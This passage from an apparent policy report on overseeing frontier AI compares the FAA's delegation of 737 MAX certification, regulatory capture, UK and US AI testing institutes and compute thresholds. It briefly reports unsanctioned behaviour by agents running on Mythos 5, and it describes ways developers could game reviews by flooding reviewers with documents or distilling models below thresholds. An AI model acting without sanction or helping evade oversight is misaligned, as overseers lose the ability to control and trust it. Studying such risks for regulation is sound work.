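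For each new aircraft, the FAA decides which certification work to delegate and which to keep. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the certification of the 737 MAX, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The delegated work included the plans for the flight controls and the stabiliser, which covered new software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System).

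Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members. The FAA office that oversaw it had 47 staff, of whom only 25 were engineers or technical project managers (Gates 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). The office therefore had one technical employee for about every 60 members of Boeing's unit.

### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The MAX was an update of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled, and MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing originally meant MCAS to operate only in extreme manoeuvres. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one.

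Boeing described MCAS to the FAA as a modification of the speed trim system already on the previous 737. The FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes to older models, and Boeing did not identify MCAS as one, so the FAA did not focus on it. According to Insurance Journal (2020), the FAA initially reserved the right to review MCAS itself but handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process.

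Boeing then expanded MCAS so that it could also operate at lower speeds in normal flight. FAA pilots testing the aircraft in the summer of 2016 knew about the change. But Boeing filed no certification documents describing it, and key FAA engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they had not known about it (American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* quotes the official timeline). Boeing mentioned the change in briefings to various FAA staff but played down its importance. The safety assessment it submitted also left out key assumptions about how pilots would react if MCAS malfunctioned.

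The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020), a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push down the nose of a Lion Air flight to Jakarta on 28 October 2018. A third pilot, travelling as a passenger in the cockpit, worked out that the crew could cut the power to the stabiliser. The captain's maintenance report did not mention this. The next day, MCAS activated more than 20 times on the same aircraft before the new crew lost control and all 189 people on board died.

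FAA engineers reviewed MCAS in detail only after this crash. They concluded that Boeing's safety assessment was too unclear and incomplete for an independent reviewer to fully understand how MCAS worked. FAA managers were still considering the engineers' report when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after another faulty sensor reading, killing 157 people.

The FAA's engineers would therefore not have found the flaw just by reading more. They would have had to notice that the assessment was incomplete and question Boeing, as they did in January 2019, and they would have needed to know what the agency's own test pilots knew. A regulator can receive an important fact and still miss the danger if the fact reaches only people who are not responsible for judging the safety case.

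The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. In the House committee's report, its Democratic staff took the crashes of a compliant aircraft as proof that the rules were fundamentally flawed. Illinois's AI audits could have the same weakness, because they mainly check whether a developer has complied with the state's law.

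### Pressure on the delegates

The Inspector General also found that Boeing's unit was not independent enough. Managers had pressed its members to approve work without enough time to review it. In February 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle two cases that included allegations of such pressure, and the FAA charged it another $5.4 million for breaking promises it made in 2015.

An earlier Inspector General report found undue pressure on the unit while Boeing was certifying the MAX, but none of the cases directly concerned that aircraft. The published evidence therefore does not show that this pressure explains the problems with MCAS. The records show much more clearly that Boeing told the FAA too little about MCAS and that the FAA did not ask for more.

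Boeing later reorganised the unit to protect its members from interference. In February 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's managers could still influence members' salaries and furlough ranking, according to Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing’s Safety Culture* (2024). A delegate who could lose pay by refusing an approval has the same conflict of interest as the polluters' auditors in Gujarat but, unlike them, cannot look for another client.

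Supporters of delegation can point to the safety record before the crashes. The death rate on American commercial flights fell by 95% in the two decades before 2018, according to FAA figures cited by the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The FAA was delegating work to manufacturers during much of that time, so heavy delegation is compatible with very safe flying. But better engines, training and traffic control also helped, and nobody can say how many accidents the FAA would have prevented by delegating less.

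### What the reform law requires

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Under the act's main limit on delegation, the FAA may not delegate certification work on a safety-critical design feature to Boeing until the agency itself has reviewed and verified all the assumptions about how people will behave, according to a letter from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (2025). Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew.

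These rules directly address the MCAS failure. Boeing would have to tell the FAA that the software existed, and the FAA would have to check Boeing's assumptions about pilots. Once the FAA has verified the assumptions, the law still lets it delegate the rest of the work on critical systems.

The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations the Inspector General made in 2021, but two remain open. One of these is to update the rule on changes to older models so that it deals properly with new technology. Boeing used that rule to certify the MAX as a version of a 1967 aircraft.

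### The final check on each aircraft

Approving a design is separate from approving each aircraft built to it. Every new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate confirming that it is safe to operate. The FAA used to let Boeing's unit issue these certificates too, but it took back that authority for the MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022, after a series of production problems.

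| | Approval of a design | Airworthiness certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The model | One finished aircraft |
| Main question | Does the design meet the safety rules? | Did the factory build this aircraft to the approved design, and is it safe to operate? |
| Example of a failure | MCAS | A panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024 |
| Boeing's role | Makes many of the findings for the FAA, within the limits of the 2020 law | Has issued certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft since 20 July 2026 |

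A perfect final check would not have prevented the MAX crashes, because MCAS was part of the approved design.

When the FAA took back the authority for the MAX, it said it would keep it until Boeing had fully functional quality control, according to AVweb's *FAA Takes Over All New MAX Airworthiness Certifications*, but it did not say how it would measure that. In August 2023, FAA officials asked their superiors to return the authority, saying quality was steadily improving. But the FAA's own data showed that inspectors were finding more problems per inspection, and the managers behind the request did not know about investigations then under way into pressure on Boeing's staff. The request was still awaiting approval five months later, when the panel blew out of the Alaska Airlines aircraft.

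The Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) criticised the agency for having no criteria for returning Boeing's authority to issue certificates. The FAA agreed to set specific, measurable criteria by 30 September 2025. On 29 September it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. The FAA (2025) said its inspectors would use the freed time to watch critical stages of assembly and check whether employees could report problems without fear.

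Over the next eight months, the FAA's findings on production quality were comparable in its own weeks and in Boeing's, so on 20 July 2026 it gave Boeing back the authority for all new MAX and 787 aircraft, while continuing its inspections and audits.

Alternating weeks are a sensible way to test a delegate, because the same factory produces the aircraft in both sets of weeks. The trial gave the FAA much better evidence than officials had in 2023. But the FAA's announcement gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large a difference the trial could have detected. Boeing also knew which weeks were its own and had a strong reason to be careful during the trial. Similar findings could also mean that both sides missed the same faults. The FAA could learn more by having inspectors recheck a random sample of aircraft after Boeing has certified them, as the engineering colleges did with pollution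 readings in Gujarat.

Much now depends on the FAA's inspections earlier in production, and in 2024 the Inspector General found serious weaknesses in them. Inspectors had done more than 300 audits in three years, far more than the 54 that FAA policy required. But they often chose what to examine based on their own experience, and they rarely visited outside the first weekday shift. Final assembly of the two aircraft involves more than 6,800 processes, and the FAA kept no full list of the ones it had checked. When its inspectors assessed risk at the 787 plant, they did not ask for Boeing's records of work that had to be redone.

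### What carries over to AI

The German banks show that a regulator can approve a method, require yearly checks and still receive biased results, without anyone committing fraud. An AI regulator should expect something similar once a developer's estimates determine how freely it can release a model. The bias may be much larger or smaller, since banks and AI developers face different incentives, but a regulator could look for it the same way. It could ask several developers to predict how one model will perform on a set of dangerous tasks, where the answer affects only one developer's obligations. If that developer consistently predicts lower performance than the others do, the regulator can use the gap to measure the developer's optimism.

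Interest rates also have a rough equivalent in what AI developers tell customers and investors about their models' abilities, which they have a strong incentive to make sound impressive. If a developer promises customers an agent that can run a research project alone, but tells the regulator that the same model cannot do research without help, it should have to explain the difference.

MCAS shows the risk of changing a system after its first assessment. European aviation's tables for deciding how much evidence to check would not have helped unless the FAA had known what MCAS could do. Similarly, an AI developer may write its safety case for a model that answers questions and later let the model run code or control other agents. A regulator could require the developer to send written notice of any such expansion to the people who judge the safety case, even if other officials have already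 seen the new version.

Side-by-side trials would work for routine parts of an AI safety case, such as tests of how often a filter lets through dangerous requests. Suppose that a developer and a regulator each examine separate random samples, and that the developer finds only half as many faults because it is more lenient. The sample that each needs to have an 80% chance of revealing the difference, at the usual 5% level of significance, depends on how common the faults are:

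| Share of cases in which the regulator finds a fault | Share in which the developer does | Cases that each must examine |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | About 80 |
| 2% | 1% | About 2,300 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 2 million | About 47 million |

A filter can process thousands of test requests in a day, so the first two rows are feasible. The third is not feasible for any comparison of how often models cause catastrophes, because developers release only a few models a year. The German study could measure bias because it covered about 6,000 defaults on loans under the new rules.

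A lack of accidents can be weak evidence that an aircraft is safe. In 2017, the year the FAA certified the MAX, commercial flying had its safest year on record worldwide. Airlines carried 4.1 billion passengers, and about 50 died. Those figures did not reflect the danger of MCAS, which had been in passenger service for only part of the year and did harm only when a particular sensor failed.

For catastrophic risks, a regulator could still borrow the idea of a floor. It might require every developer above a certain level of capability to protect its weights to a fixed standard and monitor its most powerful agents, however low the developer's safety case puts the risk. The regulator could still give developers with good cases more freedom in other respects. But it should avoid an exemption like the European concession for apparently safe borrowers. If developers could escape the minimum by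 reporting a low enough risk, the rule would fail in the cases where they were most optimistic.

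## Can regulators gain expertise without being captured?

A regulator needs people who can tell whether a developer's safety arguments are sound, but most people who can do this for frontier AI work for the developers. Hatheway notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. A regulator without such people has to defer to developers because it can't find the mistakes in their arguments. If it recruits them from industry, or asks industry to explain the technology, it may still defer because its staff see the risks as the developers do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer.

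The delegation model helps to show how much bias a regulator can tolerate in its own experts. A developer with bias *b* causes an average loss of *b*² when it decides for itself. Suppose a regulator hires people from industry who keep a fraction *k* of that bias, and whose judgement also has an average squared error of *v*. Hiring them is better than deferring when

(*k* × *b*)² + *v* < *b*².

If the bias is 0.2, deferring to the developer gives a loss of 0.04. Experts who keep half the bias, with an error of 0.01, reduce the loss to 0.02. If they keep 90% of the bias, the loss is about 0.042, slightly worse than deferring. Experts can therefore share some of industry's bias and still improve the decision, as long as they are clearly less biased than the developer.

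### How capture happens

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as something an industry can buy from politicians with votes, money and jobs, and argued that companies usually outbid the public because each company has more at stake than any one citizen. Suppose a rule would cost one company $100 million and save ten million people $20 each. The public would gain twice what the company loses, but nobody will spend more than $20 fighting for the rule, and the company could spend millions fighting against it. Stigler tested his theory partly on the truck weight limits that American states set in the 1930s, and found that states where farmers owned many trucks tended to allow heavier loads.

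A company can also gain control through the information it supplies. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), law professor Wendy Wagner pointed out that American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, but nothing limits how much a company may send. A company can submit more than officials can digest, and groups with less money drop out. Wagner and two colleagues later studied 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution and found that, before the Environmental Protection Agency published its proposals, industry had contacted it more than 100 times as often as public interest groups had.

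Developers could use the same tactic in a safety case. AI has made long documents easy to write, and a reviewer who can study 40 pages a day would need 125 working days to read 5,000 pages. Even if every page were true, the reviewer might never reach the weak step in the argument.

Officials may also come to share an industry's outlook without being threatened, paid or overwhelmed with paperwork. James Kwak, another law professor, called this cultural capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). He argued that regulators are more receptive to people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status and people they know socially. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim why its supervisors had missed the dangers in the banks. One person told him that capture had set in within three weeks of their starting the job.

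A shared outlook is the hardest of these to detect, because the officials sincerely believe what they say. In AI it could also make officials stricter. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute come partly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that they privately worry about the safety of new systems and that many want more government intervention. Researchers at the developers have raised similar fears in public, so a regulator that hires from their safety teams may get sceptics.

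### What counts as proof

A regulator that agrees with a company may simply think the company is right. Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, and the economic historian David Moss complained in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars diagnose capture too readily. They would require anyone alleging it to

- say what policy would serve the public interest, in enough detail that others can dispute it,
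- show that actual policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted,
- show that the industry intended this and did enough to bring about a good part of the change.

They also distinguish weak capture, which leaves the public better off than it would be with no regulation, from strong capture, which leaves it worse off. Most alleged cases are probably weak, so fixing the regulator usually makes more sense than abolishing it.

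This standard is demanding enough to exclude some cases of Kwak's cultural capture, because a company may influence its regulator's outlook without planning to. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes a broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition all successful lobbying counts as capture, which makes the term less useful for deciding whether a particular regulator can be trusted.

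### Officials who move to industry

An official who hopes for a job in industry can do favours for future employers or impress them with tough enforcement. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Overall, the evidence favoured the second possibility, because lawyers who went on to private careers enforced the law more aggressively. The researchers did find signs of favours in some limited circumstances.

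Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. The extra patents were of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

The difference may depend on who is hiring. A law firm that defends companies against the commission wants someone who knows how to win such cases, so a tough record helps a candidate. A patent examiner, however, may be reviewing an application from a prospective employer. An official who reviews an AI developer's safety case and then applies for a job there is in a position much closer to the examiner's, and has only a few frontier developers to apply to.

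Officials' past jobs in industry also matter. William Gormley found in 1979 that members of the Federal Communications Commission who had worked in broadcasting were more likely than their colleagues to vote for the industry's position, though party also mattered. None of these studies measured how many mistakes the officials caught, so they cannot show whether the expertise was worth the bias.

### The US offshore regulator before Deepwater Horizon

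On 20 April 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig and killed 11 people. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars in royalties from them and policed their safety. Lord Cullen had criticised a combination much like this in Britain 20 years earlier.

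The Interior Department's inspector general reported in May 2010 that inspectors at the Lake Charles office in Louisiana had accepted hunting trips, meals and football tickets from companies. One inspector had examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there and had reported no violations. But most of the gifts dated from before 2007, and nobody has linked them to the Macondo well.

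The agency also lacked expertise. It had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 installations in the Gulf. Almost half the inspectors who answered an internal survey thought their training was insufficient, and some said they relied on company representatives to explain the equipment they were inspecting. Days before the blowout, MMS approved BP's plan for temporarily closing the well. One of the most important checks in that operation was a test of whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back the oil and gas. MMS rules did not require the test or say how to do it, and the rig's crew misread the result.

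The clearest evidence of capture is that in the early 1990s MMS considered requiring every company to run a safety management system, but did not do so. The rule would have brought American practice closer to the British and Norwegian approach. According to *Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission's report on the disaster, industry resisted and the system remained voluntary until after the blowout. This comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test, because Britain and Norway had shown what a plausible safety policy looked like, American policy stayed where industry wanted it, and industry had openly worked for that result.

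Even so, the political scientist Christopher Carrigan argues, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, that capture is a poor explanation of the agency's failure. Presidents, Congress and much of the public wanted more domestic oil and the revenue it brought. On his account, MMS neglected safety mainly because elected politicians had asked it for oil and revenue instead. Both explanations could be partly right, since politicians respond to oil companies as well as to voters, but they suggest different remedies. Rules on gifts would not help if elected politicians wanted production, and extra inspectors would achieve little if they had to ask the company how its equipment worked.

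The government split MMS up after the disaster, so that the office selling leases no longer enforced safety.

### Favours in single cases, lobbying over rules

If a regulator judges each safety case on its merits, outsiders would struggle to spot a favour to one company, because every case is different and much of the evidence is secret. A fixed rule makes such exceptions easy to see, but developers have more to gain from influencing the rule than from influencing a single decision. If a lenient decision is worth $20 million to a developer and it expects 15 decisions, a lenient rule that settles them all is worth $300 million.

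Companies lobby over rules, often successfully. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) compared comments on 40 American rules with the final texts and found that agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction others wanted. In 2023, *TIME* obtained documents showing that OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose AI systems as inherently high-risk. The text that the European Parliament approved that June did not treat them that way. Other companies had argued for the same thing, and some officials may have agreed on the merits, so the documents are better evidence that OpenAI lobbied than that its lobbying changed the text.

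Companies sometimes lobby for stricter rules. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that he was deeply suspicious of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while pressing for new regulation, which could amount to "moat digging", or keeping out smaller rivals (Mondaq). TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* makes a related point about OpenAI's support for mandatory independent testing, which rich companies can afford more easily. A $10 million testing bill would be 2% of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million and 0.02% for one that takes in $50 billion.

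*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that established professions threatened by AI, such as law and medicine, could also capture a central AI regulator and use it to block competition. It proposes letting developers opt into certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. In return, developers would be protected from some lawsuits. This would move the problem of capture to the certifiers, because developers could shop around for a lenient one.

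Removing officials' discretion can also make oversight less effective. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues ran a separate experiment that doubled the number of government pollution inspections at some plants and assigned the extra ones at random. The plants complied only slightly more. The regulator's own staff had been using local knowledge to visit the worst polluters, and the researchers estimated in 2018 that inspections chosen this way cut pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. Severe AI risks need this kind of judgement more than most risks do, because a rule cannot list dangers that nobody has thought of. Rules should probably set minimum protections and deadlines, while officials remain free to investigate further wherever something worries them.

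### Capture in AI policy

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how industry might capture the field. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
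| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These are opinions about what could happen, and they don't measure how often it does. The most common answer is still a useful warning for safety case reviewers. A developer that persuades officials to worry about one danger, such as biological weapons, may get an honest, expert review of it while nobody examines the others. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources all make capture more likely, and that AI has all three.

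### The British and American institutes

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests frontier models. Neither is a regulator.

| | AI Security Institute (UK) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | More than 100 | A "tiny" division, according to the Associated Press |
| Yearly budget | About £66 million, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million |
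| Director | Henry de Zoete | No permanent director |
| Access to models before release | By voluntary agreement | By voluntary agreement |
| Power to demand a model or stop its release | None | None |
| Publication of results | Publishes evaluations | Stopped publishing evaluations in 2026 |

The AI Security Institute has shown that a government can hire experts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, although it pays less than the private sector. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*). The institute had designed the network without a deliberate way in and had turned off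 the models' safeguards against hacking. Its willingness to publicize the result suggests that OpenAI has not captured it.

By then, however, GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for about two weeks, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. OpenAI made the decision to release the model, though the institute could inform it.

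The institute's leaders have close links with the developers. Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance team, became the institute's vice-chair in September (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist until this year, previously led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elsewhere in British government, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). ARIA does not review safety cases, and a career in industry isn't evidence of leniency, as the securities lawyers show. But so few people have the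 relevant skills that any British regulator would have to manage such conflicts constantly.

CAISI has more basic difficulties with money and leadership. Its $10 million would pay for at most ten of the moderately deep audits that Brundage and colleagues call level 2. One director lasted only days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency has been standing in since (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). A bill in Congress would write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*).

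The centre has also turned to industry for tests. In October Scale AI, a data company in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025, published a benchmark for chemistry risks through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics fear that the centre will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department made the move necessary, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

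CAISSI has stopped publishing its results, but this is not proven capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. The public plausibly has an interest in seeing the results, but nobody has shown that developers caused the centre to stop publishing them. OpenAI has asked for more money and support for the centre. The pressure on CAISSI appears to come from the government above it, as Carrigan thinks it did at MMS.

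### Mythos 5.1 and the limits of goodwill

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only, without first submitting it to the British institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and that similar American organisations did get access.

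Anthropic gave no public reason for the restriction. The institute later wrote that the company had made clear at the time that no organisation outside the United States had the model (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reports that Anthropic declined to comment but had said it was working with the American government to widen access at home and abroad. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for the restriction, but nobody has confirmed it.

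Later that month the White House did ask OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior American official said the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Access resumed after 17 days. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, but conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

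A tester in this position depends on developers even if its staff are independent-minded. Shortly before the Mythos 5.1 launch, the institute published an account of unsanctioned behaviour by agents running on Mythos 5. No evidence connects that account with Anthropic's decision, but an institute that needs each developer's goodwill to test the next model has a reason to soften its criticism.

A legal right of access would remove that reason. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Parliament to create one and, as Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains, to give powers of refusal to a new regulator separate from the institute. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also recommends that the institute be independent and stay out of regulation. Developers may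 talk more freely to scientists who cannot punish them. But the new regulator would rely on the institute's experts, and the institute would have to tell it about any danger they found. British law would still have limited reach over a developer with no British business to lose.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Rotating reviewers is among the best-supported safeguards against capture. For many American banks, federal and state supervisors take turns examining the bank on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. More lenient state supervision was associated with more bank failures, but the researchers found no sign that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. They could measure the difference in ratings only because both supervisors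 examined the same banks. In a laboratory game about bribery, Klaus Abbink (2004) found that pairing officials with a new briber each round cut bribes by almost half. Since reviewers need time to learn an AI developer's systems, a regulator could keep a team for several releases and replace part of it at a time.

**Cooling-off periods** delay an official's move to industry. They should reduce the value of the official's contacts more than the value of their skill, because the value of contacts fades. Contacts are worth a lot. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues (2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. But a long ban on all AI work would deter the people a regulator needs, and the evidence on securities lawyers suggests that it could remove a motive for officials to be tough. A narrower ban, on joining a developer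 whose case the official has recently reviewed, would target the behaviour found among patent examiners.

**Levies** can pay for higher salaries without depending on a yearly budget vote, and Britain's nuclear regulator already recovers most of its costs from the companies it oversees. But levies risk capture when a company can choose its regulator. American banks could take their fees to another regulator by changing their charter. Washington Mutual, a savings bank that collapsed in 2008, supplied 12% to 15% of the income of the Office of Thrift Supervision. A Senate investigation found that the office had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years and had done little to make it correct them. An AI levy should therefore be compulsory and set by law, particularly since one developer might pay a large share of it.

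**Second teams** have some direct support from Gujarat, where they were one of the changes that made auditors report more honestly. The second team should have a real reason to disagree. In experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking than people told to play devil's advocate.

The direct evidence for **published reasons** is the weakest of any of these safeguards, but other safeguards depend on them. Outsiders can't apply Carpenter and Moss's test for capture without a record of what a regulator decided and why. A regulator could withhold dangerous details and still publish which claims it checked, which it took on trust and whether its own staff disagreed.

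If Carrigan is right, none of these safeguards would have helped much at MMS, because they protect officials from companies but not from ministers. Fixed terms for a regulator's head and a legal duty to publish would give more protection against ministers.

### A direct test for bias

A regulator could find out whether its recruits from industry improve or weaken its reviews by assigning reviewers to safety cases at random. If reviewers from industry accepted 60% of claims and their colleagues accepted 40%, about 100 claims per group would usually be enough to detect the difference, though more would be needed if a few reviewers judged most of the claims. The difference alone would not show bias, since the recruits might know better which claims are sound.

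A regulator could distinguish between the two explanations by planting errors in practice safety cases. Suppose reviewers who used to work for developers catch 80% of the errors in most practice cases, while other reviewers catch 60%. The former developer staff then have expertise worth hiring. If they catch only 50% in cases that seem to come from a former employer or a company that is hiring, the regulator has also measured their bias and knows which cases not to assign them. The regulator would need to disguise the practice cases well and keep records long enough to see where its reviewers work next.

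## Can severity be judged before the review, and by whom?

Even expert, independent reviewers can miss a dangerous model if somebody has already rated it low-severity and sent it for a quick check. A regulator that reviews severe risks more closely has to estimate severity before the review begins, when it knows least about the system. The developer knows more, but a low estimate saves it time and money. Lawmakers and companies sort AI systems by four main measures: the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue or spending, the results of capability tests, and the size of the possible harm.

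### Where the thresholds stand

The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model that used less, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of July 2026. Kodama and Chen note that the AI Office can exempt a developer that used more.

American lawmakers mostly set their thresholds at ten times as much compute. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, combines a compute threshold with two tiers of company size. Anthropic (2026) proposed the lower European figure and its own test of company size in a June policy framework. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the company's draft bill turns that framework into legal text.

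| Law or proposal | Training operations | Size of the developer | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | None | No figure |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | "Large": more than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ | "Large": more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. "Very large": more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Same as California |
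| Anthropic's framework and draft bill | More than 10²⁵ | More than $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Same as California |

### Compute, company size and harm

Compute is the easiest measure to know early. A developer plans it before training starts, and a regulator can check it against records of chips and electricity without testing the model. But it is only a rough guide to danger. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ after 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months.

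A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models therefore has to rise over time, while one meant to cover a fixed danger, such as help with a biological weapon, has to fall. The House of Representatives bill would let the regulator raise its compute threshold but not lower it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which also starts at 10²⁶, would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but Biometric Update reports that Congress would have to approve it first.

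The European Commission has a duty to update its threshold when technology makes this necessary. Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although the threshold dated from 2023 and tens of models would soon pass it (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). He had earlier reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025).

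A developer can stay below a compute threshold by training a small model on a larger model's answers, which gives the small model much of the larger one's ability for a fraction of the compute. The developer can also train a model less and give it more time to work on each question. Even an honest developer has to decide which computations count, and the European Commission (2025) added an annex on training compute to its guidelines.

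Revenue and spending are easy to audit, and thresholds based on them spare companies that couldn't afford to comply. But they measure a developer's ability to pay for a review better than the need for one. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would hire an auditor to check whether it follows its own safety framework. Only a very large one would need a licensed outside body to assess whether the framework is adequate. To count as very large, a developer would have to pass both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a company that had spent $20 billion and taken in $4 billion in revenue over three years would avoid the second check, whatever its model could do. It could keep its revenue low by giving the model away, even by publishing the weights. Anthropic's framework closes this gap because a developer can qualify on either revenue or spending.

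The size of the possible harm is closest to what the regulator wants to know, but nobody can measure it in advance. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading developers have disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, so a regulator would have to rely on forecasts. The usual harm thresholds also can't distinguish one frontier model from another, since a model that might contribute to 60 deaths and one that might contribute to 60 million both exceed them.

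The thresholds apply to a single incident, so a developer could argue that related attacks are separate incidents. Four related cyberattacks costing $300 million each would do $1.2 billion in damage, but none would reach the threshold if they were counted separately. A developer could also argue that its model did not "materially contribute" to the harm, or that the information the model gave was already public.

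### The circularity of capability tests

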